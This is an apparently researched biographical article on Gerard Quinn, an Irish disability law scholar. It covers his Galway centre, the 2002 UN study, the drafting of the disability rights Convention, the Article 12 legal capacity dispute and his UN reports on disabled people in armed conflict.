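# Gerard Quinn: Irish disability law scholar and UN Special Rapporteur

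## Education, academic posts and public offices

Gerard Quinn is an Irish barrister and legal scholar who works on the rights of disabled people. He founded the Centre for Disability Law and Policy in Galway, later held chairs at Leeds in England and Lund in Sweden, and was the United Nations' Special Rapporteur on the rights of persons with disabilities from 2020 to 2023. He matters to the field mainly for his work on the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities. He co-wrote the 2002 UN study that helped start its negotiation, and he took part in the drafting. He built the Galway centre to help governments carry out the treaty, and as Special Rapporteur he applied it to war, disability services and artificial intelligence.

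That treaty is the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities ("the Convention"), which the UN General Assembly adopted on 13 December 2006 and which came into force on 3 May 2008. According to Human Rights Watch's *A Radical Transformation for Disability Rights* (2026), it aims to ensure that people with disabilities have the same human rights and freedoms as everyone else. A state that ratifies it must repeal laws that conflict with it and pass new ones where they are missing. Swarna Latha R explains in *Participation Without Authority?* (2026) that Article 4(3) turned the disability movement's slogan "Nothing about us, without us" into a legal duty for states to consult disabled people closely on laws and policies, including those not specifically about disability.

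A Special Rapporteur is an independent expert whom the UN Human Rights Council appoints to investigate and report on one subject. The holder can question governments, publish findings and recommend changes, but cannot order a state to do anything, so much of the work is persuasion. In the UK Government's *UN Human Rights Council 61 interactive dialogue on persons with disabilities* (2026), the British delegation described the UK's voting arrangements for disabled people, then asked the Special Rapporteur how states could collect better data on disabled people's participation in politics.

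Reasonable accommodation, a term that recurs throughout Quinn's work, means a change fitted to one disabled person's circumstances so that they can exercise a right or do a job on an equal basis with others. For example, an employer might install screen-reading software at the request of an office worker who is losing her sight, even though nobody else in the office needs it. Under the Convention, refusing such a change counts as discrimination unless it would put a disproportionate or undue burden on the employer.

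### From Galway to Harvard and into public service

Quinn earned degrees in political science and law in Galway, trained at the King's Inns in Dublin and joined the Irish Bar in 1983. He then earned a master's degree (LL.M.) and a research doctorate in law (S.J.D.) at Harvard Law School, according to NUI Galway's *Professor Gerard Quinn*. His subjects in the 1980s were legal history, international law and civil rights law, and he writes in *Disability Rights*, a short piece for the Open Society Foundations, that he had no idea he would apply them to disability. His interest in disability dates from around 1990, when the United States enacted the Americans with Disabilities Act, which treats the exclusion of disabled people as a matter of civil rights.

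Quinn's first public posts were in Ireland, where he was director of research at the Law Reform Commission, the state body that proposes changes to Irish law, and sat on the government's Commission on the Status of People with Disabilities. He also worked as a temporary civil servant in the European Commission, where he drafted its new approach to disability in 1996, according to the University of Leeds' *Professor Gerard Quinn takes up a chair at the School of Law*.

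In the early 2000s the governments of the Council of Europe, which is separate from the European Union and has more member states, elected Quinn to its committee on social rights. The committee monitors how states meet their treaty commitments in areas such as work, housing and social security, and he became its First Vice President. He also served two terms on the Irish Human Rights Commission, then the national human rights institution, a public body independent of government that promotes and monitors human rights. He later joined the scientific committee of the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency in Vienna, which, according to the Galway Advertiser's *Prestigious EU appointment for NUI Galway law professor*, oversees the quality of the agency's research. In 2012 President Michael D. Higgins appointed him to the Council of State, which advises the President on constitutional questions.

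Apart from the job in Brussels, nearly all of these posts were on bodies that advise or monitor governments. Quinn has spent much of his career in positions where he could only persuade, and the centre he built in Galway also relied on persuasion.

### The Centre for Disability Law and Policy

The centre grew out of a smaller Disability Law and Policy Research Unit, which the university, then the National University of Ireland, Galway, opened in January 2001 inside its Irish Centre for Human Rights, with Quinn as convenor. The unit was to assess Irish law against foreign and international law, promote a new Disabilities Bill, and join the UN debate on whether disabled people needed their own convention, according to the University of Galway's *New Disability Law and Policy Research Unit established in NUI Galway* (2001). The unit opened eleven months before the General Assembly set up the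 Ad Hoc Committee in which states negotiated the Convention.

The Centre for Disability Law and Policy was formally established in 2008, according to its *Submission to the Department of Justice and Equality* (2013). Mary Robinson, a former President of Ireland and former UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, publicly launched it on 3 April 2009, as NUI Galway reported in *Mary Robinson Launches New Centre for Disability Law and Policy* (2009).

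Most of the centre's early money came from The Atlantic Philanthropies, which had supported Quinn's research in Galway before the centre existed and gave €137,000 in 2006 to plan it. The foundation's *Centre for Disability Law and Policy (CDLP)* dates the main grant, €2.8 million over 48 months, to 2007. The foundation also commissioned the fullest account of what the centre did with the money, Parker's *A Case Study in Policy Entrepreneurship* (2015). The study is warm throughout, as one might expect of commissioned work, and is most useful where it quotes officials and activists who had no stake in the grant. Parker puts Atlantic's total core support at €4.3 million, which the centre used to raise another €8 million elsewhere. The grants freed Quinn to spend most of his time on the centre and paid for a business manager, since work plans did not interest him.

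Quinn thought that to be useful, academics should look for an opening in the policy process, even a narrow one, and work backwards to the research that could use it. "By and large government knows what's wrong," he told Parker, so he wanted researchers to put most of their effort into solutions that governments had not yet explored.

A doctoral programme was already running at the launch, and a one-year master's in international and comparative disability law began in 2011. By May 2015 the centre had produced 32 master's graduates and seven doctors of law and policy, with 16 more doctorates under way, and about 500 people had attended its one-week summer school. One of the master's graduates, Elizabeth Kamundia, had been a disability rights officer at Kenya's national human rights commission. She told Parker that she had known what to look for when monitoring the right to education, but had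 found legal capacity (the standing to hold rights and to make decisions that the law recognises) much harder to define. Back in Kenya, she wrote the commission's report on legal capacity.

The centre's best-documented effect on Irish law was also in legal capacity. The old law gave people with intellectual disabilities, some mental health conditions or dementia only limited rights to make their own decisions. The centre worked with 15 mental health, disability and ageing organisations, whose interests sometimes conflicted. It drafted proposals, circulated them for comment and agreement, submitted them to government and met the officials responsible. Carol Baxter, the Department of Justice official who oversaw the drafting of the new bill, told Parker that the centre's influence had been "pivotal". She said her team had set out to improve matters but still thought in a paternalistic way,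 and that the centre moved the bill towards autonomy with support. David Stanton, who chaired the parliamentary committee on justice, said that the department reversed its approach after his committee worked with the centre on a report. Both spoke while the bill was still before parliament, to an author whom the centre's funder was paying. But they were among the people the centre had lobbied, and Baxter had little reason to call her own department's starting point paternalistic if it was not.

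In June 2015, after a parliamentary committee had debated more than four hundred amendments to the Assisted Decision-Making (Capacity) Bill, civil society groups felt that the bill could have gone further to secure the rights of older and disabled people (University of Galway, *Civil society organisations comment as Assisted Decision-Making Bill passes Committee Stage*, 2015). Quinn's centre was part of a coalition of more than 15 organisations working on the bill. The President signed the Act on 30 December 2015 (Ordinaire, *Who Decides now and to What Extent?*, 2017), but it did not take effect until 26 April 2023 (Downey, *Information on the Assisted Decision-Making (Capacity) Act*). Under the Act, everyone is presumed able to decide for themselves, and a person who has difficulty can appoint someone to assist.

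The centre also worked abroad. It supported the working group that drafted a general comment on equal recognition before the law for the Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, an expert body that monitors how states carry out the Convention and publishes general comments to interpret it. In Brussels, the centre challenged the use of EU structural funds, which finance development in member states, to build residential institutions for disabled people. Georgette Mulheir, who ran Lumos, a charity that works to end the institutionalisation of children, told Parker that campaigners had plenty of evidence of harm but no answer when officials asked whether the spending was unlawful. Quinn could show that it breached the Convention. A report from the centre in 2012 made the legal case, and the EU changed its rules the following year.

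Parker's conclusion that no new money would go to institutions looks too confident in hindsight. Quinn went on to co-direct a project tracking how states spent the funds, and in 2018 he and seven other scholars were still arguing in a legal memo that the EU was not permitted to invest them in long-term residential institutions.

The Irish disability activist Donal Toolan was not satisfied with the centre and wanted it to argue in newspapers and on air, as well as in submissions to government. Parker also saw a danger in its reliance on Quinn and in the end of Atlantic's core funding in late 2014. The centre has continued despite both concerns. Eilionóir Flynn, its deputy director from 2013, later became director, and the Ford Foundation's *National University for Ireland, Galway* lists $450,000 in core support from October 2023 to September 2027. The University of Galway (2026) counted 138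 delegates from 33 countries at the seventeenth summer school in June 2026.

### Leeds and Lund

Quinn left the directorship for two part-time chairs. He joined the School of Law at Leeds in January, probably in 2017 or 2018. The University of Leeds' *Professor Gerard Quinn joins CDS* gives the month but not the year. The Raoul Wallenberg Institute's *Gerard Quinn*, a biography that mentions a talk of November 2016 as recent, still describes him as director of the Galway centre. The Digital Repository of Ireland's *Oral history interview of Gerard Quinn*, the catalogue entry for an interview he gave in 2018, lists both new posts.

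The second post was the Raoul Wallenberg Chair of Human Rights and Humanitarian Law at the Raoul Wallenberg Institute in Lund. He took it up at about the same time as the Leeds chair and divided his time between the two cities. Leeds valued his links with Wuhan and Fudan universities in China. In Lund, he and the researcher Anna Bruce worked on how disabled and older people in China fared in the Covid-19 pandemic.

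At Leeds, Quinn belonged to the Centre for Disability Studies and the Centre for Law and Social Justice. The university already had a Disability Law Hub when he arrived, with nine legal academics and several doctoral researchers under Professor Anna Lawson. *University launches Disability Law Hub*, the university's announcement, describes a launch on 15 April and cites university rankings from 2015, which suggests it was in 2016, when Quinn was still in Galway.

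Online biographies still list Quinn as the current holder of one or both of his chairs, at Leeds and Lund. He held both in October 2020, when the UN appointed him Special Rapporteur. By June 2021, the Raoul Wallenberg Institute's *The Year In Review 2020* (2021) described him as the previous holder of its chair at Lund and an affiliated professor, but still a professor at Leeds. Marko Milanovic holds the Lund chair from September 2025 to August 2027, according to Lund University's *Professor Marko Milanovic appointed Raoul Wallenberg Visiting Chair*.

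It is less clear whether Quinn has left the Leeds chair, and if so when. Just Security's *Gerard Quinn*, an author biography on an American website about law and security, dates from after his UN term and names no current chair. It also describes him as a former member of the Council of State, whereas his Galway profile still lists him as a member and as director of the centre. The safest description for 2025 and 2026 is professor emeritus at Galway and former Special Rapporteur, with an affiliation at the Lund institute. He has continued to write on disability law since the UN post ended.

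### Books and honours

Most of Quinn's books are collections he edited with colleagues. *The UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities: European and Scandinavian Perspectives*, with Oddný Mjöll Arnardóttir, came out in 2009, a year after the Convention took effect. He edited the first five volumes of the *European Yearbook of Disability Law* with Lisa Waddington; the fifth appeared in December 2014. Parker describes the yearbook as a response to the lack of any authoritative source of legal research on disability at the European level. *Genetic Discrimination* (2015), with Aisling de Paor and Peter Blanck, discusses the case for a European law against discrimination on genetic grounds. *Disability Law and Policy: An Analysis of the UN Convention*, with Charles O'Mahony, followed in 2017.

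Rehabilitation International, the disability organisation whose delegation he led in the treaty negotiations, gave him its Presidential Award in 2009 for his work on the drafting. The Irish government named him a "Champion of EU Research" in 2011 for the European projects and doctoral networks he had led. One of these, a €3.7 million network called DREAM, trained 14 doctoral researchers at five universities. In 2014 the United States International Council on Disability honoured him jointly with Senator Tom Harkin. The European Association of Service Providers has given him a lifetime achievement award. He has held visiting or honorary posts at Harvard, Haifa, Sydney, Melbourne, Hyderabad, Wuhan and Shanghai.

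Lund University made Quinn an honorary doctor of law. He is named in its programme for the ceremony of 28 May 2021, *Lunds universitets doktorspromotion* (2021), and its law faculty's list, *Honorary Doctorates*, also has him under 2021, although Just Security dates the degree to 2022.

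## The 2002 UN study and the drafting of the Convention

In 2000 the UN Commission on Human Rights invited Mary Robinson, the High Commissioner for Human Rights, to examine how the UN could better protect disabled people's rights. Her office (OHCHR) commissioned a study from Quinn's research unit in Galway, with support from the Irish government. Quinn wrote it with Theresia Degener, a disabled German law professor who later chaired the Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities. Anna Bruce, Christine Burke, Joshua Castellino, Padraic Kenna, Ursula Kilkelly and Shivaun Quinlivan also contributed.

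In *Human Rights and Disability* (2002), Quinn, Degener and colleagues examined how well the six main UN human rights treaties served disabled people and whether the UN needed another one. Two are general treaties, one on civil and political rights and the other on economic, social and cultural rights. The other four deal with torture, racial discrimination, women and children. States that join a treaty send periodic reports to a committee of experts, which questions the states and publishes its conclusions.

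### What the study found

The researchers read about 147 recent state reports, chosen for availability and geographic spread. They also sent questionnaires to disability organisations, about 80 of which replied, and to national human rights institutions. They did not claim their evaluation was scientific. In the executive summary they call the institutions' response rate good given the time available, but in the chapter on the institutions they call their conclusions tentative because the response was not high. That chapter's findings are best read as examples.

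The figures on complaints do not depend on that sample. Individuals can complain to the Human Rights Committee, which monitors the treaty on civil and political rights, if their state has accepted the procedure. Quinn and colleagues found only about nine complaints on disability, and the committee had declared most of them inadmissible without ruling on whether the state had broken the treaty. At least one complaint led to a useful ruling, in which the committee held that states must accommodate the needs of disabled prisoners. The Committee against Torture had received one complaint about disabled prisoners and rejected it because the complainant had not exhausted domestic remedies.

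Many governments still treated disability as a welfare matter in their reports, even those under the treaty on civil and political rights. Reports on social rights described services without connecting them to independence, and few states reported consistently on discrimination against disabled women. The national institutions were active in research and commenting on draft laws but rarely went to court. None had helped a disabled person to sue. Only Australia's had submitted arguments in someone else's case, which concerned the sterilisation of girls, and only Sweden's Disability Ombudsman had brought a case, for a man whom an employer had allegedly turned down because of a hearing impairment.

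These findings show neglect, but not that the treaties were inadequate. Many disability organisations told the researchers that they lacked money and staff and struggled to find out how the treaties applied to them. The nine complaints might mean only that hardly anyone had tried to use the treaties. To justify a new treaty, the study had to explain why better use of the old ones would not be enough.

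### The case for a new treaty

Quinn and colleagues began by arguing that societies had treated disabled people as objects of pity, protection or medical treatment rather than as subjects with rights who make their own decisions. They compared this with the old English rule under which a woman lost her separate legal personality when she married, a kind of "civil death". For disabled people, they wrote, civil death came at birth or when they became disabled. They rejected the medical model of disability, which locates the problem in a person's body, and located it mainly in society. For example, when architects design buildings for people who can walk, a wheelchair user's exclusion looks like a consequence of her impairment rather than of the design.

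The six treaties already protected disabled people, because they protect everyone, but in practice the committees and governments overlooked disabled people, a problem the study calls invisibility. Much of the study is about correcting this within the existing system. It recommends that states consult disability organisations on their reports and nominate disabled people to the committees, and that the committees publish general comments on disability. It also recommends that OHCHR assign at least one full-time member of staff to disability, which suggests that the subject had received little attention, and that the Commission on Human Rights consider appointing a Special Rapporteur on the human rights of disabled people, a post that Quinn took up 18 years later.

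The researchers favoured a new treaty partly because they thought the existing committees, which had many other groups to consider, could give disability only limited attention, however well they worked. A committee dedicated to disability could develop expertise that the others would borrow. The treaty would also give governments a clearer statement of their duties and let disability organisations concentrate on one treaty instead of dividing their effort among six. It could adapt general rights to disabled people's circumstances and join civil rights to social ones, since a formal freedom is of little use to someone who lacks the support to exercise it.

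One objection was that a separate treaty might weaken the existing ones. If drafters reworded established rights, they could cast doubt on the originals, and if disability had its own committee, the other six might leave the subject to it. Some also feared that singling disabled people out would reinforce the stereotypes that kept them apart. Quinn and colleagues replied that a new treaty would support the existing ones. States had adopted treaties on women, children and racial discrimination without removing those groups from the general treaties, and the women's treaty had made other committees more alert to gender. But they accepted that the fear of stereotyping was genuine and might cause a backlash.

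The treaty on children's rights partly tests the argument that an explicit provision draws attention to disability, because it was the only one of the six with an article on the subject. States reported on disabled children fairly regularly, which supports the argument. However, according to OHCHR's *Report of the United Nations High Commissioner for Human Rights on progress* (2004), most States discussed them only under that article and the one on non-discrimination, and few considered them under the other rights. The article made disabled children more visible but tended to confine them to their own part of the report. The study's reply does not rule out that a whole treaty on disability would have the same effect.

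### Did the study launch the negotiations?

The General Assembly set up the Ad Hoc Committee on 19 December 2001, before the study was finished. Quinn and Degener presented their preliminary findings in Geneva on 14 January 2002, to a meeting that included more than 30 states. According to OHCHR's *Human rights of persons with disabilities* (2002), the participants also discussed the General Assembly's resolution. OHCHR sent a summary of the study to the Commission on Human Rights in February, and the UN published the full text by Quinn and colleagues in October or November.

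The idea of a treaty was also older than the study, which records the following history. Leandro Despouy, a UN rapporteur, had set out the advantages of a treaty in 1992. In 1998 supporters put a paragraph on a convention into a draft resolution of the Commission on Human Rights, then withdrew it for lack of support. Rehabilitation International called for a treaty in 1999, and several international disability organisations did so jointly in the Beijing Declaration soon afterwards.

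OHCHR's 2004 report mistakenly gives the creation of the Ad Hoc Committee as the best example of developments since the study's publication in 2002. The report's own footnote dates the resolution that created it to December 2001.

The General Assembly had asked the Ad Hoc Committee only to consider proposals for a treaty. The committee did not decide to negotiate one until its second session, in June 2003, so for about 18 months the study could still affect the outcome. It responded in detail to governments that doubted the need for a treaty, and it had the backing of the UN human rights office. Quinn also made the case for a treaty to an Irish parliamentary subcommittee in April 2003. The study probably helped win the argument for negotiating, but it is hard to establish how much, because disability organisations and several governments were pressing for the same result.

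The study's effect on the older treaties is also uncertain. In 2004, OHCHR believed the study was improving how states reported on disability. But OHCHR had commissioned the study, only ten states had sent information about their response to it, and the treaty negotiations were drawing attention to disability at the same time. Of 34 recent reports on civil and political rights, 23 mentioned disability, mostly briefly or as a welfare issue. Russia called the study a useful reference but dismissed its recommendations as the authors' personal views, with no consequences for states.

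### Quinn's part in the negotiations

Impact Iran's *Mr. Gerard Quinn*, a biography from his time as Special Rapporteur, lists his roles in the negotiations as head of Rehabilitation International's delegation to a Working Group in 2004 and lead "focal point" for the global network of national human rights institutions. He seems to have held them one after the other.

The Ad Hoc Committee created the Working Group in June 2003 to prepare a first draft. It met in New York from 5 to 16 January 2004 and consisted of 27 governments, 12 non-governmental organisations and the South African Human Rights Commission, which represented national institutions (United Nations, 2004). Rehabilitation International, whose delegation Quinn headed, was one of the 12, so he held that role during those two weeks.

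During the session a smaller group discussed reasonable accommodation. On 14 January Rehabilitation International reported widespread agreement on what the concept meant, according to Landmine Survivors Network's *UN Convention on the Rights of People with Disabilities* (2004), a daily summary of the talks. The members had not settled whether refusing to accommodate someone should count as a form of discrimination. They asked Rehabilitation International to draft a footnote setting out what they agreed on and left the rest to the Ad Hoc Committee.

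The summary does not name the delegation's speaker. Two years later, on 31 January 2006, a speaker for the National Human Rights Institutions (2006) told the Ad Hoc Committee that they had chaired the smaller group. This speaker was almost certainly Quinn, because he had led the delegation that reported for the group and he represented the national institutions late in the negotiations.

The speech returned to the question that the group had left open. The speaker supported a proposal from Canada, Australia, Liechtenstein, the European Union and others to define discrimination so that it included the denial of reasonable accommodation. Some governments feared that this would let courts enforce social and economic rights in general. The speaker replied that an accommodation is usually modest, often costs nothing and does not require wholesale structural change. The proposal succeeded, and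 Article 2 of the Convention includes the denial of reasonable accommodation in its definition of discrimination. The speaker also backed an EU amendment to replace "not" with "unless" in the definition of reasonable accommodation, but it failed.

Quinn's work for the national institutions probably began after the Working Group. Binchy (2003) and McClain (2003) spoke for them at the Ad Hoc Committee's session in June 2003, in *Joint Statement on behalf of National Human Rights Institutions* and *Joint Statement of National Human Rights Institutions* respectively. *Human Rights and Disability*, a manual by Crowther, Quinn and Rekas that shares its title with the 2002 study, places his role in the "closing stages" of the drafting. Quinn co-wrote the manual, so this is partly his own account, but it fits the speech of January 2006.

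The institutions' main contribution concerned monitoring. The National Human Rights Institutions' *Draft Text on Monitoring* (2005), presented that August, would have required each state to maintain an independent body to monitor the treaty at home. A state that already had a national human rights institution would extend that institution's mandate. In *Monitoring and Implementation Mechanisms at the International and National Levels* (2006), the institutions asked states to have an office inside government put the treaty into effect and a separate body outside government check on progress.

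Article 33 of the Convention has this structure. It requires a focal point within government and a separate national monitoring framework with at least one independent mechanism. States must take account of the Paris Principles, the UN's standards for the independence of national human rights institutions. The institutions' draft had also used these principles. The institutions had an interest in the result because, as Asia Pacific Forum's *Monitoring implementation of the Convention* explains, governments commonly give them the monitoring job.

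The institutions modelled their proposal on the Optional Protocol to the Convention against Torture and said that the International Disability Caucus, a coalition of disability organisations, held broadly similar views on national monitoring. Some of Article 33's wording also appears in an EU text of 31 January 2006, which responded to a facilitator's proposal and is reproduced in the United Nations' *Comments, proposals and amendments submitted electronically* (2006). The institutions also wanted compulsory national action plans, a full-time global advocate for disability rights, and a monitoring committee with half its members from a list drawn up by the High Commissioner, but the Convention includes none of these.

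Quinn was "one of the drafters" in the sense that he belonged to the Working Group that prepared the first draft, led discussion of one of its central concepts and later spoke for a delegation that proposed text. No article can safely be attributed to him. The Working Group was not formally a drafting committee, and governments negotiated the final wording.

### Article 12 and the dispute over substitute decision-making

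Article 12 requires states to recognise that disabled people have legal capacity on an equal basis with others, and to give them access to the support they may need to use it. Many states had guardianship laws that allowed a court to appoint someone to decide for a disabled person, which is called substitute decision-making. In supported decision-making, the person keeps the right to decide. A supporter might explain a tenancy agreement in simple language, or help a landlord understand someone who communicates by gesture.

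Governments were divided over legal capacity from the beginning. According to Landmine Survivors Network, Canada said in January 2004 that some situations would need substituted decision-making, and Sweden wanted an appeals process for people who might lose their legal capacity completely. *Update on the UN Convention on the Rights of People with Disabilities* lists Article 12 as one of three "difficult issues remaining" after the early 2006 session. In *Shared Personhood*, the historian van Trigt (2026) attributes the eventual recognition of legal capacity partly to an alliance of disability groups, including survivors of psychiatry, who understood what was at stake when the law let others decide for them.

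The 2002 study already reflected Quinn's approach. If disabled people had suffered a civil death, the remedy was to restore their full legal personality, as reformers had done for married women. In early 2006 the national institutions went further and proposed that disability as such should not relieve anyone of civil or criminal responsibility. On this view, someone with full legal capacity can make a contract and can also be sued for breaking it. In criminal law, the proposal might have threatened the insanity defence, and the Convention does not include it.

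In a later chapter for *The Cambridge Companion to Human Rights Law*, Quinn read Article 12 as a statement about everyone. He replaces lawyers' usual picture of a person who reasons and decides alone with one that includes "the myriad of supports – formal and informal – that we all rely on", and calls the resulting idea "shared personhood", as van Trigt recounts. A company director takes advice from accountants, and most people talk to family or friends before a major operation, yet nobody suggests that they have lost the capacity to decide. On this reasoning, a disabled person's need for more help does not justify taking the decision away from them. Quinn regards this idea as an unintended result of Article 12, so his reading concerns what the article implies and is not evidence of what governments meant to agree to.

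In its first general comment, in 2014, the Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities said that states must abolish all substitute decision-making and replace it with support, not just offer support alongside it. It said that if real efforts fail to establish what a person wants, others should act on the best interpretation of the person's will and preferences, not on their own view of the person's best interests.

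States that disagree can point to Article 12(4), which requires safeguards to ensure that measures last for the shortest time possible and are reviewed regularly. They can argue that this wording makes most sense if some measures restrict a person's control. They can also point to a patient in a coma, for whom somebody has to decide. The committee's defenders can answer that guardianship also began as an exception, and that officials extended it to many people who could have decided with help.

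The coma case is less decisive than it looks, because both sides accept that another person must act and differ mainly over the standard that person should follow. The harder case is someone who clearly expresses a wish that others consider dangerous, such as a man in a psychotic episode who refuses treatment. Supported decision-making points towards respecting his refusal, while substitute decision-making allows others to override it. Shared personhood explains why he should have help deciding, but not what to do if he still refuses.

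The dispute remains open, including in Ireland, which entered a reservation to Article 12 when it ratified the Convention in 2018. In August 2026 Ireland told the UN that it would keep the reservation and continue to allow substitute decision-making where "necessary", according to The Irish Times' *Ireland will retain substitute decision-making for disabled people when ‘necessary’, UN told* (2026). The 2015 Act that Quinn's centre helped to shape reflects the same compromise, since it provides for assistance but also lets a court appoint a representative to decide for someone who cannot.

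## UN Special Rapporteur, 2020–2023: war, peace and disability services

The Human Rights Council appointed Quinn Special Rapporteur in October 2020. He succeeded Catalina Devandas Aguilar, the first holder of the post, which the council had created in 2014. He wanted governments to listen to disabled people when responding to Covid-19, climate change and armed conflict, according to the University of Leeds' *School of Law Professor appointed to prestigious United Nations role*. He also wanted to draw attention to what disabled people contribute to peace-building and development.

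The Human Rights Council had encouraged Quinn to work on war. When it renewed the post in 2020, it asked the holder to consider humanitarian situations and acknowledged resolution 2475, which the Security Council had passed in 2019 to protect disabled people in armed conflict. Heba Hagrass, who succeeded Quinn in November 2023, describes this in her first report, *Rights of persons with disabilities* (2024).

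Special Rapporteurs also visit countries, at the government's invitation, to assess how far disabled people enjoy their rights. Quinn took office during the Covid-19 pandemic, which probably explains why his visits came late in his term. He presented reports on the European Union and Jordan in March 2023 and visited Georgia that September. Afterwards, Quinn (2023) commented on Georgia's legal capacity rules, its efforts to close institutions and its lack of community mental health services. Hagrass says that the Special Rapporteurs found some form of guardianship in all 11 countries they visited in the post's first decade.

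In his 2022 report on the EU, *Report of the Special Rapporteur on the rights of persons with disabilities*, Quinn's main recommendation was that the EU shift its funds "once and for all" from residential institutions to services that let people live in the community. This was predictable, as he and the Galway centre had been seeking the change for a decade.

### The first report on war

Quinn's largest project in the post was a series of three reports to the General Assembly on disabled people in war and peacemaking. In the first, *Rights of persons with disabilities* (A/76/146, 2021), he asked how far the laws and institutions that deal with war take account of disabled people. He analysed 39 replies to a questionnaire for states, armed forces, national human rights institutions and civil society, and consulted a group of experts on 1 June 2021. The International Disability Alliance, a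 global network of disabled people's organisations, contributed to the report and then welcomed it.

In 2002 Quinn had argued that the human rights committees overlooked disabled people. He now made the same criticism of nearly every institution concerned with war. He found that humanitarian agencies had made the most progress, and 32 states had endorsed a charter on including disabled people in aid. International prosecutors had made the least progress. Quinn reasoned that if at least 15 per cent of any population is disabled, war crimes must have disabled victims, yet hardly any investigation had focused on them. Among armed forces, he singled out Denmark, whose 2020 military manual refers to the Convention, and Finland, which told him it trained soldiers to protect vulnerable groups.

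Quinn thought that international humanitarian law, which governs how wars are fought and whom they must spare, already covered disabled people. The Fourth Geneva Convention of 1949 gives particular protection to "the wounded and sick, as well as the infirm". He objected to the medical view of disability behind this language, and to the way armed forces applied the general rules as though every civilian could hear a siren, read a leaflet and run. His remedy drew on inclusive equality, the idea in the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities that equality requires removing barriers and accommodating difference as well as treating people alike. Under this idea, an army that gives everyone the same warning does not treat them equally if some cannot hear it.

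He recommended that armed forces assume at least 15 per cent of civilians in any area of operations are disabled. He also recommended that they write the Convention's rule on armed conflict into their manuals and consult disabled people's organisations. He asked prosecutors to look for crimes against disabled people, and the Security Council to include disability in the mandates of peace missions.

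### Article 11

Quinn wanted the manuals to include Article 11 of the Convention, which requires states to take "all necessary measures" to protect disabled people in situations of risk, including armed conflict, natural disasters and humanitarian emergencies. States must do so in line with their obligations under international law, including human rights law and international humanitarian law.

Article 11 of the Convention mentions armed conflict, and no clause allows states to suspend the treaty in an emergency. A state that has ratified it therefore cannot easily argue that the treaty is for peacetime and that only the law of war applies on a battlefield. The article relies on existing rules on choosing targets and warning civilians, rather than setting its own, and obliges states to follow them in a way that protects disabled people.

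### An evacuation warning

Suppose an army plans to retake a city district of 20,000 people. It broadcasts a warning by radio and loudspeaker, waits a few hours and plans its attack assuming the civilians have left. A deaf man on the third floor has not heard the warning. His neighbour, who uses a wheelchair, heard it, but the lift is broken and the evacuation buses have steps.

In April 2022, Quinn and Helen Durham, then director of law and policy at the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), discussed a similar case on an ICRC blog. The main rules come from Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that extends the Geneva Conventions. An attacker must take all feasible precautions to spare civilians and must give "effective advance warning" of an attack that may affect them, unless circumstances do not permit.

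Durham and Quinn judge a warning's effectiveness from the civilians' point of view. It should reach as many of them as possible, in a form they understand, and leave them time to act. The deaf man cannot hear the broadcast, so the army should also send text messages or drop leaflets. Blind residents could not read the leaflets, and some people with intellectual disabilities could not follow complicated instructions. The army therefore needs to give several kinds of warning, all in simple language.

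Besides information, the neighbour needs a vehicle that can carry her wheelchair, permission for her assistant to travel with her and a shelter she can enter without stairs. The attacker can allow extra time and agree on a safe route, but it does not control the district, so the defending side has to provide much of the practical help. The Protocol separately obliges that side to protect civilians under its control. Either side could ask local disability organisations where people need help.

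The attacker must also change its plan. Quinn assumes that about 3,000 of the district's residents are disabled. The commander cannot expect all of them to have left, and those who remain are still civilians. The commander must therefore count their likely deaths under the rule of proportionality, which forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the expected military advantage.

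These duties have limits, because "feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances, taking military needs into account. Text messages are easy to send, but a door-to-door search behind enemy lines is probably not feasible, and an army that depends on surprise may not have to give a warning. The duty of precaution requires the army to think of both neighbours beforehand and do what it reasonably can, but it does not guarantee that either escapes.

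### How far the Convention can change the law of war

Almost everything in this example follows from the law of war, which raises the question of what the Convention adds. Quinn had little reason to rely on it unless it adds something, but if it adds duties on the battlefield, governments may object that they never agreed to let a human rights treaty change the Geneva Conventions.

In his second report, also called *Rights of persons with disabilities* (2022) and numbered A/77/203, Quinn answers that the Convention changes how states should interpret duties they already have. He insists that he is "making manifest what is already there", not imposing a new obligation. He relies on the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, which holds that lawyers should read treaties on the same issue as compatible as far as possible. Words such as "feasible" and "effective" leave room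 for this interpretation. For example, an army that has learned why deaf people miss warnings can no longer reasonably call a loudspeaker announcement effective for everyone.

The ICRC's lawyers broadly agree but are more careful about the limits. Durham joined Quinn in writing that the Convention does not displace the law of war or create new protected groups. Alexander Breitegger, a senior legal adviser at the ICRC, gives his own, more detailed view of the limits in *Increasing visibility of persons with disabilities in armed conflict* (2022). He reads Article 11 as referring to states' obligations under other treaties, and as leaving unresolved two older disputes over whether human rights treaties bind a state's forces abroad and whether they bind non-state armed groups.

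These are large exceptions, since many wars involve foreign troops or rebel groups. If a rebel force were attacking the city district, the Convention might not bind it, but the law of war would still require it to take precautions. Quinn therefore has a practical as well as a diplomatic reason to base the duties on the law of war.

Quinn does not always keep to that position. On proportionality, he writes that commanders should ask whether an attack would contribute to high mortality or injury among disabled people "and should therefore be deemed excessive". The established test compares civilian harm with military advantage, which Quinn does not mention here. He probably means that commanders must not undercount disabled people's deaths or give them less weight, which existing law can accommodate. If he means that many disabled deaths make an attack unlawful whatever its military value,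 he is proposing a new rule.

The Convention also adds some duties away from the battlefield. States that have ratified it must consult disabled people, including on military policy, and collect data on disability. Durham and Quinn treat both duties as relevant to military planning. So the claim that nothing new is required is true of the rules of attack, but not of everything a defence ministry has to do in advance.

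### Soldiers and disabled people in the same room

In his second report, Quinn asked whether armed forces carried out these duties in practice. With the ICRC, the International Disability Alliance and the Diakonia International Humanitarian Law Centre, he brought officers and disabled people's organisations together in Africa, Latin America, and the Middle East and North Africa. Each group met for three days within a week. Participants received a briefing on the law, worked through three hypothetical cases and then drafted joint recommendations. Quinn also received 22 written submissions.

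The disability organisations reported that soldiers had beaten and even killed deaf people because they did not recognise sign language and sometimes mistook it for witchcraft. A deaf participant was certain that soldiers at a checkpoint would have beaten him if bystanders had not stepped in. Families fleeing an attack often left disabled relatives behind. One father took his cow instead of his son, who had an intellectual disability, and explained that at least the cow gave him milk.

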